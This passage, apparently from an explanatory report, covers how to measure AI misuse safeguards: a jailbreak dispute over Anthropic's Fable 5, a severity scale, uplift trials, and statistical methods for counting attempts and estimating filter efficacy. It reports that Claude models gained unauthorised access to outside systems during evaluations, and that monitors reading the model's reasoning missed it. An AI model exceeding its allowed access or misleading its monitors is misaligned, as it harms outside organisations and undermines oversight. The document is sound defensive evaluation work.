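Anthropic objected that the technique was narrow. As the company understood it, users asked the model to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. The vulnerabilities in the demonstration it reviewed were minor and already known, and other public models could find them without any bypass. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a statutory process, but argued that if a narrow jailbreak were enough to recall a model, no company could release a new one.

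Over the next two weeks Anthropic reviewed the report with the government and Amazon, and tested other models on the same findings. Less capable models, including Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model tested could reproduce the one exploit demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from the previous year.

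This is good evidence that the findings in Amazon's report gave attackers little they could not get elsewhere. It is weaker evidence about the technique, which might have done more on harder targets. Anthropic says the technique exposed none of the model's unique abilities, but its post does not include the number of tries for each model. A flaw is also easier to find when the tester already knows which code contains it. Anthropic ran the comparison itself while its main product was suspended. The US government's testing centre gave a favourable verdict on the strength of the safeguards, not on this comparison.

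Anthropic then trained a new classifier, which Anthropic says blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases. The classifier also raises more false alarms during routine coding and debugging. When it blocks a request, the system passes the request to Opus 4.8, one of the models that could find the same vulnerabilities. The new classifier therefore probably prevents very little harm from the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report. Its value depends on harder cases where the technique might also have worked, which nobody has publicly measured.

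The government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to some US organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned on 1 July. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said officials had worked with the company "to analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

### A severity score that depends on the date

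The dispute was hard to settle partly because companies and governments had no common way to describe how serious a jailbreak is. Anthropic has since published an early draft of a Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Reviewers score each jailbreak on four axes.

| Axis | What reviewers assess | What earns a low score |
|---|---|---|
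| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond their existing tools | Scanners or weaker models can do the same |
| Breadth | How many targets, tasks or attack types the technique works on | It works on a single vulnerability |
| Ease of weaponisation | The effort and skill needed to turn a known technique into an attack | It takes expert prompting and many retries |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can obtain the technique | It takes months of specialist work, or a trusted finder keeps it secret |

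The sum of the scores sets the level, from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Reviewers can raise the level, for instance if the model has revealed a new critical flaw in widely used software or if no quick fix exists, but they cannot lower it. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the finding is CJS-0.

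Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a flaw disclosed in December 2021 in widely used logging software. Suppose a jailbreak had led a model to find the flaw that month, when, as the example assumes, no other tool could. The jailbreak would have been serious because the capability gain was real. Today every scanner detects Log4Shell, so the same jailbreak producing the same output scores CJS-0, even though the filter would have failed in the same way both times. A company that tracked only CJS levels could therefore see severity fall while its filter remained just as weak.

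The baseline also affects what counts as a breach. Anthropic wants Fable 5's classifiers to block the discovery of vulnerabilities that other widely available models cannot easily find, and it treats finding the rest as low-risk. When a competitor releases a better model, some vulnerabilities become easy to find without Fable 5, so the number of breaches can fall even if the classifiers haven't changed. To compare breaches from two periods, an evaluator has to score both against the tools available on a single date.

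Keeping the four scores separate also helps, because capability gain and breadth describe how much an attacker gets from a breach, while the other two affect how many attackers will manage one. A public jailbreak with a small gain and a secret one with a large gain could have the same total score, though the first is likely to produce many minor incidents and the second a few serious ones.

### Randomised uplift trials

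Anthropic's comparison covered only a few findings. Researchers run uplift trials to estimate how much a model helps a whole class of attackers. They randomly assign people to work with the model or with baseline tools, give everyone the same task and compare the results. Ideally, the graders do not know who had the model. Random assignment makes the groups similar in skill and motivation, apart from chance differences.

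*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in a working laboratory. For eight weeks in summer 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience attempted five tasks that stand in for the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence. One group had only the internet, while the other also had the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with the safety classifiers switched off. This gave the second group access similar to that of an attacker who had completely bypassed the classifiers. Four of the 77 people with models (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%).

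This result doesn't establish that the models gave no uplift, because there were too few completions. The 95% interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models could have cut success by three-quarters or more than doubled it. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%, but the trial ended up with only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The group with models got further on 21 of 22 intermediate steps. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks after the trial, they estimated a 1.4-fold improvement, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

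Results for work at a computer are very different. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) compared novices with and without models on eight sets of biology problems, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with models were 4.16 times as accurate (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). On three of the four sets with an expert comparison, they beat experts who had only the internet. A review, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), concludes from such results that uplift may be much larger for digital analysis than for laboratory work. A single jailbreak could therefore help a great deal with some steps of a project and hardly at all with others.

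The models often performed better alone than the novices did with their help, so a more experienced user could have gained more from them. Trials with novices can therefore underestimate how much a breach would help skilled attackers.

Good answers from a model do not guarantee uplift. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes an Amazon trial in which 527 non-experts wrote hypothetical plans for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. Some had only the internet, some had an unreleased model from the start, and some wrote a plan without the model and revised it with the model on a second day. Experts scored the plans without knowing which groups had used the model.

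The researchers set their threshold in advance. The model had to produce a statistically significant increase of at least 10% of the scale on at least one measure of plan quality, for both new plans and revisions. Only the radiological plans met this threshold. Yet experts rated the instruction as expert-level or better in 19% of biological cases and 69% of chemical ones. Amazon then added training and filters to address the radiological weakness, and when it repeated the test, the model no longer exceeded the threshold. Used this way, an uplift trial also tests a safeguard, because it measures how much help the model still gives.

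AI assistance has large effects in cybersecurity. In *Beyond Automation*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) paired 40 penetration testers (people who break into networks with permission to find weaknesses) by experience and randomly gave one of each pair an AI coding agent. After eight hours on identical test networks, testers with the agent averaged 65.95 points for what they had found, compared with 26.75 for those without it. Thirteen of the 20 testers with the agent got into the internal network, compared with three of the 20 without it. The same agent never got in when working alone.

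The agent ran on DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, an open-weight model the researchers chose partly because its safety restrictions rarely interrupted such work. Anyone judging a breach of a closed model such as Fable 5 should therefore use the 65% who got in with an open model as the baseline. Using the 15% who got in without AI would overstate the breach's effect by including help that was already available.

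Some trials use a rival model as the control. In Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), 20 people without a scientific education had five hours to plan the reconstruction of a historic pandemic virus, half with the company's open-weight model Beam and half with the existing open model Kimi K3. The average score was 0.4 with Beam and 6.6 with Kimi K3, but 17 of the 20 participants scored zero, and one Kimi user earned most of that group's points. Reflection AI concludes that neither model offers novices material uplift. The trial cannot support that conclusion because no group worked without AI and the sample was small. One of the ten Beam users scored above zero, so the true share of novices who would do so with Beam could be as high as 39% (a one-sided 95% bound).

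### Tasks that are too easy to show uplift

When almost everyone fails, as in the Beam trial, a task is too hard to show a difference. A task that everyone can do is equally uninformative. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, define misuse uplift on a set of tasks T as

Δ(T) = r_attack(T) − r_weak(T)

where r_attack is the share of tasks that an attacker completes by getting around a strong model's safeguards, and r_weak is the share that a weaker model without safeguards completes when simply asked. If the weak model already manages 80%, uplift cannot exceed 20 percentage points, even if the strong model solves everything.

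With a simple jailbreak, most of the models Brown and colleagues tried scored above 80% on the chemical, biological and cybercrime parts of HarmBench, a widely used set of harmful requests. Web searches and open-weight models were enough for most tasks in existing safety tests, so a high score on these tests shows that a safeguard let something through but gives little idea of what an attacker gained.

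To build a better test, Brown and colleagues had a strong model write 4,800 candidate questions. They kept the 4,042 on which several strong models agreed about the answer, then the 1,227 that a safety-trained model refused, and finally those that two weaker models usually got wrong. That left 50 biology questions, plus some on cybersecurity. Weaker models could therefore answer most of the questions that the safety-trained model refused, so a count of refusals is a poor measure of how much harm a safeguard prevents. Scores on the final questions correlated at 0.94 with models' general skill in biology, compared with 0.11 for the older question set they came from.

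Amazon's findings about Fable 5 resemble the questions that Brown and colleagues discarded. Every model could produce the exploit demonstration, so it could not show whether Fable 5 had an advantage. A more informative test would apply the same technique to vulnerabilities that weaker models had failed to find.

Such a test also becomes outdated quickly. The two weak models that Brown and colleagues used date from 2024. In 2026 Reflection AI tested 13 open models on laboratory knowledge about dangerous human pathogens, and all scored between 48% and 61%. According to the test's makers, a score of 31% is already better than the median expert's. Free tools may now easily answer questions that they couldn't in 2025, so an evaluator has to filter the questions again before using them to judge a new breach.

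### When every developer points to another

Companies also use the baseline to decide how much protection a model needs. A model's marginal risk is the difference in risk between releasing it and some baseline. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, found that the safety policies of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon allowed for comparison with competitors' models. OpenAI's policy, for example, let it relax safeguards if a rival released an equally dangerous model without comparable safeguards.

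An obvious objection to this comparison is that it lets every developer use the others as an excuse. Suppose three companies' models all help with the same kind of attack. Each company can truthfully say that its own weak safeguard gives attackers no extra help, because they could use the other two models. The help would disappear if all three companies repaired their safeguards, but the first to do so would achieve nothing by itself. Williams and colleagues compare this to a worker exposed to asbestos at five mines, when exposure at any two is enough to cause disease. Each mine's operator could claim that its own precautions would have made no difference, yet some courts would hold all of them liable. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticises Microsoft's policy on similar grounds, because it makes the company's view of risk depend on how much risk other companies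 accept.

Defenders of the comparison reply that one company cannot repair another's model, and that blocking widely available help has drawbacks. Anthropic argues that if many models can find a vulnerability, it is better to let Fable 5 find and fix it too. OpenAI's policy requires the company to announce any relaxation of its safeguards and to stay more protective than the rival. These are good reasons to consider what existing tools allow when deciding how urgently to repair a particular jailbreak. They do not show that the combined risk from all the models is acceptable, and if a company promises only to be slightly more protective than the least careful company, the least careful company still sets the standard.

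Small increases can also compound. If each of ten successive releases raises risk by 5% over the one before, each increase looks harmless, but total risk grows by 63% (1.05¹⁰ ≈ 1.63). *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns of exponential growth for this reason, and *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes that shifting baselines can hide the increase.

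One remedy is to keep a second, fixed baseline. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* distinguishes a baseline with, say, only the technology of 2023 from one that includes the most dangerous models already available, and finds that developers are inconsistent about which they mean. In the example of the 60 attackers, the breach raises the success rate by five percentage points over today's open models and by 13 points over the tools of 2023. Repairing the filter would therefore lower the success rate by five points, while the 13-point figure shows how far the threat has grown since the company made its plans. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) adds that increases should be measured in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from sharks.

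Even the smaller figure assumes that attackers would switch to the other tools. Williams and colleagues doubt this. Attackers may not know that a less protected model exists, may find it hard to run, or may get more from two models together than from either alone. Some harms, such as bad medical advice, also grow with the number of users regardless of what competitors do.

Real cases support some of that doubt. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes spies and criminals who ran cyber operations with Claude models, although free tools for automating attacks were available. Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on Fable 5 or Mythos 5. It sees only the attackers who chose Claude, so the cases cannot show how many others used open models. But they show that some attackers stay with a monitored commercial model even when an unmonitored alternative exists. Against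 those attackers, a repaired filter may prevent more harm than the baseline comparison suggests.

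## Counting attempts in live traffic with imperfect detectors

Unlike a red team, a company monitoring its real users does not know how many attempts have been made, so it cannot turn a count of breaches into an estimate of efficacy. If it counts attempts using the log of the filter that protects the system, any attempt that the filter misses and nobody else reports will be missing from both the count of attempts and the count of breaches.

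Suppose attackers make 2,000 attempts in each of two quarters. In the first, the filter blocks 1,980 and outsiders report 10 of the 20 breaches, so the company records 1,990 attempts and an efficacy of 99.5%. In the second, attackers learn a new trick and the filter blocks only 1,000 attempts. Outsiders report 10 of the 1,000 breaches, so the company records 1,010 attempts and an efficacy of 99%. The company would conclude that the threat had halved and that the filter was working about as well as before, when the threat is the same and the filter is stopping only half of it.

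The number of blocks can also rise without any new attempts. Anthropic's classifiers have an adjustable safety margin, a zone of mostly harmless requests that they block as a precaution. Anthropic made this margin larger for Claude Fable 5 than for earlier models, which would produce more blocks from the same traffic. Where no detector runs, the log is empty, as with the 133 million contractor exchanges described in The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

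A better method is to estimate prevalence, the share of all conversations that involve an attempt, by counting with a detector other than the filter and correcting for that detector's errors. The correction requires the detector's sensitivity (the share of harmful conversations it flags) and its false-positive rate (the share of harmless conversations it flags).

### Claude's assessments of its own conversations

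*Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector that Anthropic has used since June. After each of Claude's answers, the system adds a short instruction to assess the conversation. Claude then states whether the conversation involves a potentially harmful request, what kind of harm, how urgently a person should review it, and whether Claude refused. This takes little computing power because the model has just processed the conversation.

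On Claude Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier had flagged as potentially harmful, and 94% of those it had marked as high priority, at a false-positive rate of 1%. The stronger classifier is also an AI model working from written instructions, so the 78% measures agreement between two models. The share of truly harmful conversations that self-assessment catches could be higher or lower. If the stronger classifier catches 80% of truly harmful conversations, self-assessment catches at least 62% (78% of 80%), and up to 82% if it also catches all those the stronger classifier misses.

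Zhang and colleagues report that self-assessment has revealed large-scale misuse that the other methods had not identified. A harmful conversation that only self-assessment flags would count as a false positive when self-assessment is scored against the stronger classifier.

The Chinese news site 凤凰网 gives an example in which self-assessment uncovered more than 100,000 serious violations involving child abuse by a single business customer (*每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户*, 2026). If one in 10,000 conversations were harmful, it would take a billion conversations to produce 100,000 harmful ones. Finding or missing one such customer can therefore greatly change the estimated prevalence, so it helps to count accounts as well as conversations.

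The same article notes that Claude learned to assess conversations from a stronger model, so it shares that model's blind spots. It also reports that sensitivity rose from about 16% in the smallest of four models tested to 96% in the largest, at the same false-positive rate. When a company upgrades its model, the number of true flags can therefore rise several times over even if users' behavior doesn't change.

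### Seventy-eight true flags and ten thousand false ones

Suppose one conversation in 10,000 involves an attempt, and the detector's 78% detection rate and 1% false-positive rate are accurate. A million conversations then contain 100 attempts, of which the detector flags 78. It also wrongly flags 1% of the 999,900 harmless conversations, or 9,999. The total is 10,077 flags, about 100 times the number of attempts, and fewer than one flag in 100 is correct.

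The epidemiologists Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published the standard correction in 1978, for medical screening tests. The flagged share of all conversations has two parts:

flagged share = sensitivity × prevalence + false-positive rate × (1 − prevalence)

Solving for prevalence gives

true prevalence = (flagged share − false-positive rate) ÷ (sensitivity − false-positive rate)

With the figures above, this is (0.010077 − 0.01) ÷ (0.78 − 0.01) = 0.0001, or one in 10,000, as it should be.

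The correction is reliable only if the false-positive rate is known very precisely. If the true rate is 1.01% instead of 1%, the same 10,077 flags give an estimate of minus 30 attempts per million conversations. If it is 0.99%, they give 230. The number of flags in a million conversations also varies by chance, typically by about 100 from one sample to the next, which is more than the 78 true flags. To reduce the standard error to a tenth of the prevalence, an evaluator would need about 170 million conversations and a false-positive rate known to within a thousandth of a percentage point.

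The formula works well for common behaviour. If 5% of conversations involved an attempt, the same mistake about the false-positive rate would change the estimate only from 5% to 4.99%.

For rare behaviour, the usual remedy is to have people check the flags. If reviewers read all 10,077 and confirm 78, they remove the false positives, and the count only needs correcting for missed attempts. Dividing 78 by the detector's sensitivity of 0.78 gives 100 attempts. Reading a random 1,000 of the flags takes less work but gives a much less precise estimate. Reviewers would confirm about eight, and the 95% interval would run from about 45 to 204 attempts per million.

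Grouping flags by account also removes many false positives. According to 凤凰网, Anthropic groups flags by organisation every night and sends accounts with several high-risk flags in a day to its safety team. Suppose an innocent user has ten conversations a day. The chance of at least one false flag is almost 10%, but the chance of three or more is about one in 8,800. Someone who makes ten harmful requests is practically certain to get at least three. This calculation assumes that false flags fall on users at random. In practice, a security researcher or crime novelist may set off the detector every day, so the benefit is probably smaller.

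### Error rates from test sets

Companies usually measure a detector's error rates on a prepared set of examples, which may be too small or too unlike real traffic for counting attempts. Anthropic tested a classifier for questions about nuclear weapons on synthetic conversations. It detected 94.8% of the harmful ones, raised no false alarms, and labeled 96.2% of all the conversations correctly. These figures imply that almost three-quarters of the test conversations were harmful, but such conversations are rare in live traffic.

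A detector that flags none of n harmless conversations in a test could still have a false-positive rate of up to about 3/n. A test with 300 harmless conversations could therefore show only that the rate was probably below 1%. Showing that it was probably below one in 10,000 would take 30,000 harmless conversations with no false flags.

Synthetic examples also raise doubts about estimates of a detector's sensitivity. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) took starting points from existing benchmarks and had copies of one model, Gemma 4, write everything else. It used other models to check the results, partly because Gemma was also serving as a monitor. Tests like this are useful for comparing detectors but are weaker evidence of how many real attackers a detector will catch, since those attackers may write quite differently and try to avoid notice.

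Two detectors can give very different counts on the same test data. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) built a small classifier that reads the internal activity of Reflection AI's model Beam while Beam is running. The classifier caught 93.1% of harmful passages, while a text monitor based on the model Kimi K3 caught 72.7%. A company that switched from the text monitor to the classifier would see 28% more true flags from the same attacks.

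These two sensitivities cannot go directly into the Rogan–Gladen formula, which needs both error rates in the same unit. Alfano and colleagues measured the sensitivities on short passages but set the 5% false-positive limit on whole records of an agent's work. A long record contains many passages that could each trigger a false alarm, so the false-positive rate per passage is probably much lower than 5%.

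### Reading what the detector did not flag

Human review of the flags removes false positives but does not reveal how much the detector missed. The most direct way to find out is for reviewers to read a random sample of the conversations it did not flag.

Random audits need large samples when the behaviour is rare. In the example of a million conversations, 989,923 have no flag, and 22 of those involve an attempt. If reviewers read 10,000 of these unflagged conversations, there is an 80% chance that they find no attempts. That result would be consistent with as many as 300 missed attempts, which would mean a sensitivity of only 21%. To find three of the 22 on average, reviewers would have to read 135,000 conversations. If they misjudged one harmless conversation in 10,000, the audit would produce 13 or 14 false finds alongside the three real ones, so a second person should check every find.

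Stratified sampling gets more out of the same effort. Most detectors give each conversation a score and flag those above a threshold, so reviewers can take a larger share of the conversations that came close to it. Suppose 20,000 unflagged conversations scored just below the threshold and contain 18 of the 22 missed attempts. Reading 5,000 of these would turn up four or five on average, whereas 5,000 picked from all the unflagged conversations would probably turn up none. Since reviewers read a quarter of this group, each find represents four attempts. In general, the estimated number of missed attempts is the sum over all groups of

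conversations in the group × attempts found ÷ conversations read

If reviewers also read 5,000 of the 970,000 low-scoring conversations and find no attempts, that group could still contain about 580. A new jailbreak that makes harmful requests look innocent would put attempts in this group. A stratified audit is therefore good at measuring how many attempts the detector narrowly missed, but poor at ruling out a large number that it missed entirely.

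### What the overlap between two detectors reveals

A second source of detections can show what the first has missed, even if nobody knows the sensitivity of either. Biologists count fish in a lake this way. They catch some, mark them and put them back, then make a second catch and see what share of it carries a mark. The method is called capture–recapture, and its simplest estimate of the total is

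N = n₁ × n₂ ÷ m

where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers found by each method and m is the number found by both.

Suppose a company's classifier finds 120 accounts that commit fraud in one month. Reports from victims, banks and the police identify 50, and 30 accounts are on both lists. The classifier found 30 of the 50 reported accounts, or 60%. If it found the same share of all fraudulent accounts, there were 120 ÷ 0.6 = 200. The company knows of 140 (120 + 50 − 30), so both sources missed about 60. Because the numbers are small, the 95% interval for the total is wide, from roughly 160 to 235 accounts.

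The estimate assumes that the two lists are independent, meaning that being on one list doesn't make an account more likely to be on the other. In practice, careless criminals are easier to catch by any method. Suppose there are really 350 fraudulent accounts, 100 belonging to careless criminals and 250 to careful ones.

| | Careless | Careful | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent accounts | 100 | 250 | 350 |
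| Found by the classifier | 70 | 50 | 120 |
| Reported by outsiders | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Found by both | 28 | 2 | 30 |

The totals are the same as before, so the company again estimates 200 accounts and overlooks 150. When two methods tend to catch the same cases, capture–recapture underestimates the threat and overestimates how well the detector works.

The estimate can also be too high. If the company bans accounts the classifier flags before victims have time to complain, few accounts will be on both lists. Suppose there are 200 accounts, and early bans prevent 20 of the 50 reports, all 20 about accounts the classifier had found. That leaves 30 reports, the overlap falls from 30 to 10, and the estimate rises to 120 × 30 ÷ 10 = 360. A company can partly avoid this by recording reports about accounts it has already banned, but people the fraudster never reached will have nothing to report.

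Two stages of one filter, such as Anthropic's cascade, cannot serve as the two lists. Everything the second stage catches is also on the first stage's list, so m equals n₂ and the formula gives N = n₁. The company would estimate that it had missed no attempts, however many had got past the first stage.

Self-assessment would make a better separate list, since it has found misuse that other methods missed. But it comes from a Claude model that learned from a stronger one, so it probably misses some of the same cases as Anthropic's other AI classifiers. An estimate based on self-assessment and those classifiers would therefore be closer to a minimum. Reports from outside the company are fewer but more likely to include cases that every AI classifier misses.

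### Separate figures for need and for poor answers

For some harms, the company can measure how often a risky situation arises separately from how well the model handles it. OpenAI did this in October 2025 in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations*, which estimated that in a given week, 0.15% of active users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so the first figure is about 1.2 million people.

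The shares of messages were smaller, with 0.05% containing explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent and 0.01% showing possible signs of psychosis or mania. OpenAI warned that because such conversations are rare, small differences in measurement can greatly change the results. A detector that wrongly flagged 0.07% of users would produce as many apparent cases of psychosis or mania as OpenAI reported, even if no user had either.

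OpenAI reported the quality of the answers separately. On more than 1,000 difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, its automated evaluation rated 91% of the updated GPT-5 model's answers acceptable, compared with 77% for the previous version. Because OpenAI chose hard cases, the remaining 9% is not an estimate of the failure rate in live traffic. OpenAI estimated that, in live traffic, the update had cut the rate of answers falling short of its guidelines by 65%. Clinicians who rated model answers agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time, so what counts as a poor answer is also uncertain.

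With both figures, an evaluator can separate a worse safeguard from a larger threat. Suppose an update cuts the rate of poor answers by 65% while the number of people in distress triples. The number of poor answers rises by 5% (3 × 0.35 = 1.05), even though the model is much less likely to answer poorly in any given conversation. A company that tracked only complaints about poor answers might decide that the update had failed.

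Anthropic analysed 1.5 million Claude conversations and found "reality distortion" in about one in 1,300, according to The Biggish's *Anthropic finds AI assistants distort reality in 1-in-1,300 conversations, rates climbing*. The term covers cases where the AI generates false information that the user believes. The broader group of patterns that includes it became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. Because the rate combines what users bring with how Claude responds, the rise could mean that more users came with beliefs Claude could reinforce, that Claude resisted them less, or both.

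### Searching 481 million transcripts

Detection can also fail because nobody searches the right records. On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity evaluations. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. Anthropic found the incidents by scanning about 141,000 transcripts of evaluations in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet.

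To save time, the company had used an AI agent to search for the relevant transcripts, and the search missed some. Staff noticed the gap in August while preparing material for METR, an independent evaluator. The missing transcripts contained a fourth incident, from January, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems. Even a perfect detector would not have found it in July, because the scan did not include that transcript.

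Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts from red teaming, evaluations, training and other sources. An initial scan looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and sent 9.2 million transcripts (1.9%) to Claude for closer review. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as serious.

The four incidents comprised seven runs. If each run left one transcript, reviewers would have had to read about 168 million randomly chosen transcripts for a 95% chance of finding even one of the seven. Searching for a trace that every such incident should leave, such as a web address, is far more efficient, but it can miss incidents that don't leave that trace.

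The four known incidents also provide a rough check on the search. If they were typical, finding all four again suggests that the search's sensitivity is above about 47%, with 95% confidence. That bound may be too high, because Anthropic knew about the incidents when it planned the search and may have chosen signs that fitted them.

A Claude reviewer can also repeat the mistake of the model it reviews if it relies on that model's explanation. When Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's written reasoning, the monitors missed the incident involving Claude Mythos 5 because the reasoning led them to conclude that the environment was simulated. Anthropic's live blocking monitors reliably caught the same behaviour. At least one detector should therefore judge the model's actions without relying on its explanation.

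The delay matters outside the company too. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* points out that legal duties to report an incident begin only when the company knows about it. A register based on such reports could not have included the January incident before August.

### Why threat reports give no rate

Companies also publish threat reports, which describe operations they have detected and stopped. Anthropic's September 2026 report covers operations disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including spying, fraud and surveillance of dissidents. The company writes that the cases are the most notable and novel activity it has found and "aren't typical misuse".

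To calculate a rate from such a report, an evaluator would need the total number of conversations or accounts searched, the number of operations detected but left out, and an estimate of the number never detected. A list of selected cases provides none of these. If next year's report contains twice as many operations, the company may just have chosen to describe more of those it detected.

The reports are still useful evidence about the threat. A single well-documented case shows that a certain kind of attacker exists and what that attacker could do, which may be enough to prove a planning assumption wrong. If companies included routine cases and recorded how they first learned of each operation, an evaluator could compare the operations found by different sources and estimate how many all of them missed.

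Some percentages are also unusable as rates. According to Anthropic's filing for its stock market listing, customers who broke its usage policy or commercial terms brought in an estimated 5% to 7% of revenue between January and September 2026. van Ess (2026), in *How to analyze 1,503,894 words in 22 minutes*, calculates that this was at least $814 million, using only first-half revenue of $16.3 billion. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Customers It Flagged Accounted for 5% to 7% of Revenue* (2026) describes these customers as ones the company had identified, so the figure probably leaves out violators it never caught.

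This figure does have a denominator, but it is measured in dollars, so a customer who spends a million dollars counts as much as 50,000 people who spend $20 each. Customers can also break commercial terms without attempting to cause harm. The percentage could rise because more customers were breaking the rules, but it could also rise because Anthropic identified more of the existing violators or because those violators spent more.

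## Randomised holdouts and log-only operation

A company can use traffic counts to estimate how many attempts it faces, but not how much harm those attempts would do if nothing blocked them. The most direct way to measure that harm is a holdout, a randomly chosen share of users or traffic that the company exempts from the safeguard. Random assignment makes the two groups comparable, so the harm in the holdout measures the threat, and the ratio between the groups' harm rates measures how well the safeguard works, as in a vaccine trial.

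Suppose the company whose incidents rose from 20 to 60 in a quarter had left a random 5% of accounts unprotected. Assume also that every unblocked attempt succeeds and that somebody notices it.

| | Harms in the holdout (5%) | Harms in the protected group (95%) | Estimated efficacy (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter | 100 | 19 | 99% (98.4% to 99.4%) |
| Second quarter, if attempts rose | 300 | 57 | 99% (98.7% to 99.2%) |
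| Second quarter, if the filter weakened | 100 | 57 | 97% (95.8% to 97.8%) |

Harms in the protected group triple either way. In the holdout they triple only if attempts rose.

With a harms among nᵤ unprotected accounts and b harms among nₚ protected ones, the estimate is

efficacy = 1 − (b ÷ nₚ) ÷ (a ÷ nᵤ)

The evaluator gets an approximate 95% interval by multiplying and dividing the ratio of the two rates by exp(1.96 × √(1/a + 1/b)). In the first quarter this factor is 1.63, so between 0.6% and 1.6% of the harm gets through. The 100 harms in the holdout imply about 2,000 across all accounts if none had the filter, with an interval from roughly 1,600 to 2,400.

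If the company notices only a third of harms in each group, both counts fall by two-thirds and the estimated efficacy stays the same. If it later notices all of them, both counts triple, just as they would if attempts tripled. A holdout can therefore rule out a weaker filter as the cause of a rise in recorded harms, but the evaluator still has to check whether detection improved before concluding that the threat grew.

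A holdout allows harm that the filter would have prevented. With the filter on, the 100 harms in the holdout would have been about one. If a filter is 99% effective, even a 1% holdout doubles the total harm. The more effective the safeguard, the more harm is added by measuring it this way.

### Holding out whole accounts

The company randomly assigns each account to a protected group or a holdout and keeps it there. The filter blocks as usual in the protected group, but in the holdout it only records what it would have blocked. After enough time for harms to come to light, reviewers count them in both groups without knowing which group each account belongs to. They need a way of finding harms other than the filter, and they compare all accounts as originally assigned, including those that users have since abandoned.

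Harms often come in clusters. If ten attackers cause ten harms each, the 100 harms carry about as much information as ten independent ones, so the interval should be correspondingly wider.

False records are a bigger problem when the harm is rare. Suppose one unprotected conversation in 100,000 causes harm, the filter prevents 90% of it, and reviewers wrongly record one more harm per 100,000 conversations in each group. The recorded rates are then 2 per 100,000 without the filter and 1.1 with it, so the filter appears to prevent only 45% of the harm.

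For optional safeguards, the result also depends on how many people use them. *Measuring Risk* (2026), from KGI, a technology policy institute at Georgetown University, reports that often fewer than 2% of young users adopted key safety tools on Meta's and TikTok's platforms. If a tool halves the harm for the 2% who use it, comparing everyone offered the tool with everyone not offered it would show an efficacy of about 1%.

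### Letting through one blocked payment in twenty

An account-level holdout removes protection from everyone in it, even though the filter would have acted on only a few of them. Payment companies can instead let through a small random share of the cases they would have blocked. This is useful because, according to a talk summary published by PyData, Stripe never learns whether a payment it blocks was really fraudulent, and new models trained only on unblocked payments would "forget" how to detect fraud.

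*Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models* (Manapat, 2018) illustrates Stripe's solution with invented figures. Of a million payments, 900,000 score below 50 on the model's fraud scale. Stripe accepts them, and 10,000 turn out to be fraudulent. Of the 100,000 that score above 50, Stripe lets through a random 5%, and 4,000 of those 5,000 turn out to be fraudulent. Each of the 4,000 represents 20 payments, so there are about 80,000 fraudulent payments above the threshold and 90,000 in total. The model identifies 80,000 of the 90,000, a sensitivity of 89%.

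The same sample therefore measures both the total amount of fraud and the share the model misses. If missed frauds later rose from 10,000 to 30,000, Stripe could see whether total fraud had also tripled or the model was missing a larger share.

Statisticians call this inverse-probability weighting. If pᵢ is the probability of letting case i through, then

estimated total harm = sum of 1 ÷ pᵢ over all the harmful cases let through

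Cases below the threshold have p = 1 and count once. Above it, p can vary with the score. Stripe let through more payments near the threshold, where the model was least certain, and perhaps one in 1,000 or 10,000 of those with the highest scores. This prevents most of the obvious fraud but makes the estimates less stable. A fraud let through with a probability of one in 10,000 counts as 10,000 frauds, and Manapat reports that Stripe's 90-day figures jumped whenever such a payment entered or left the calculation.

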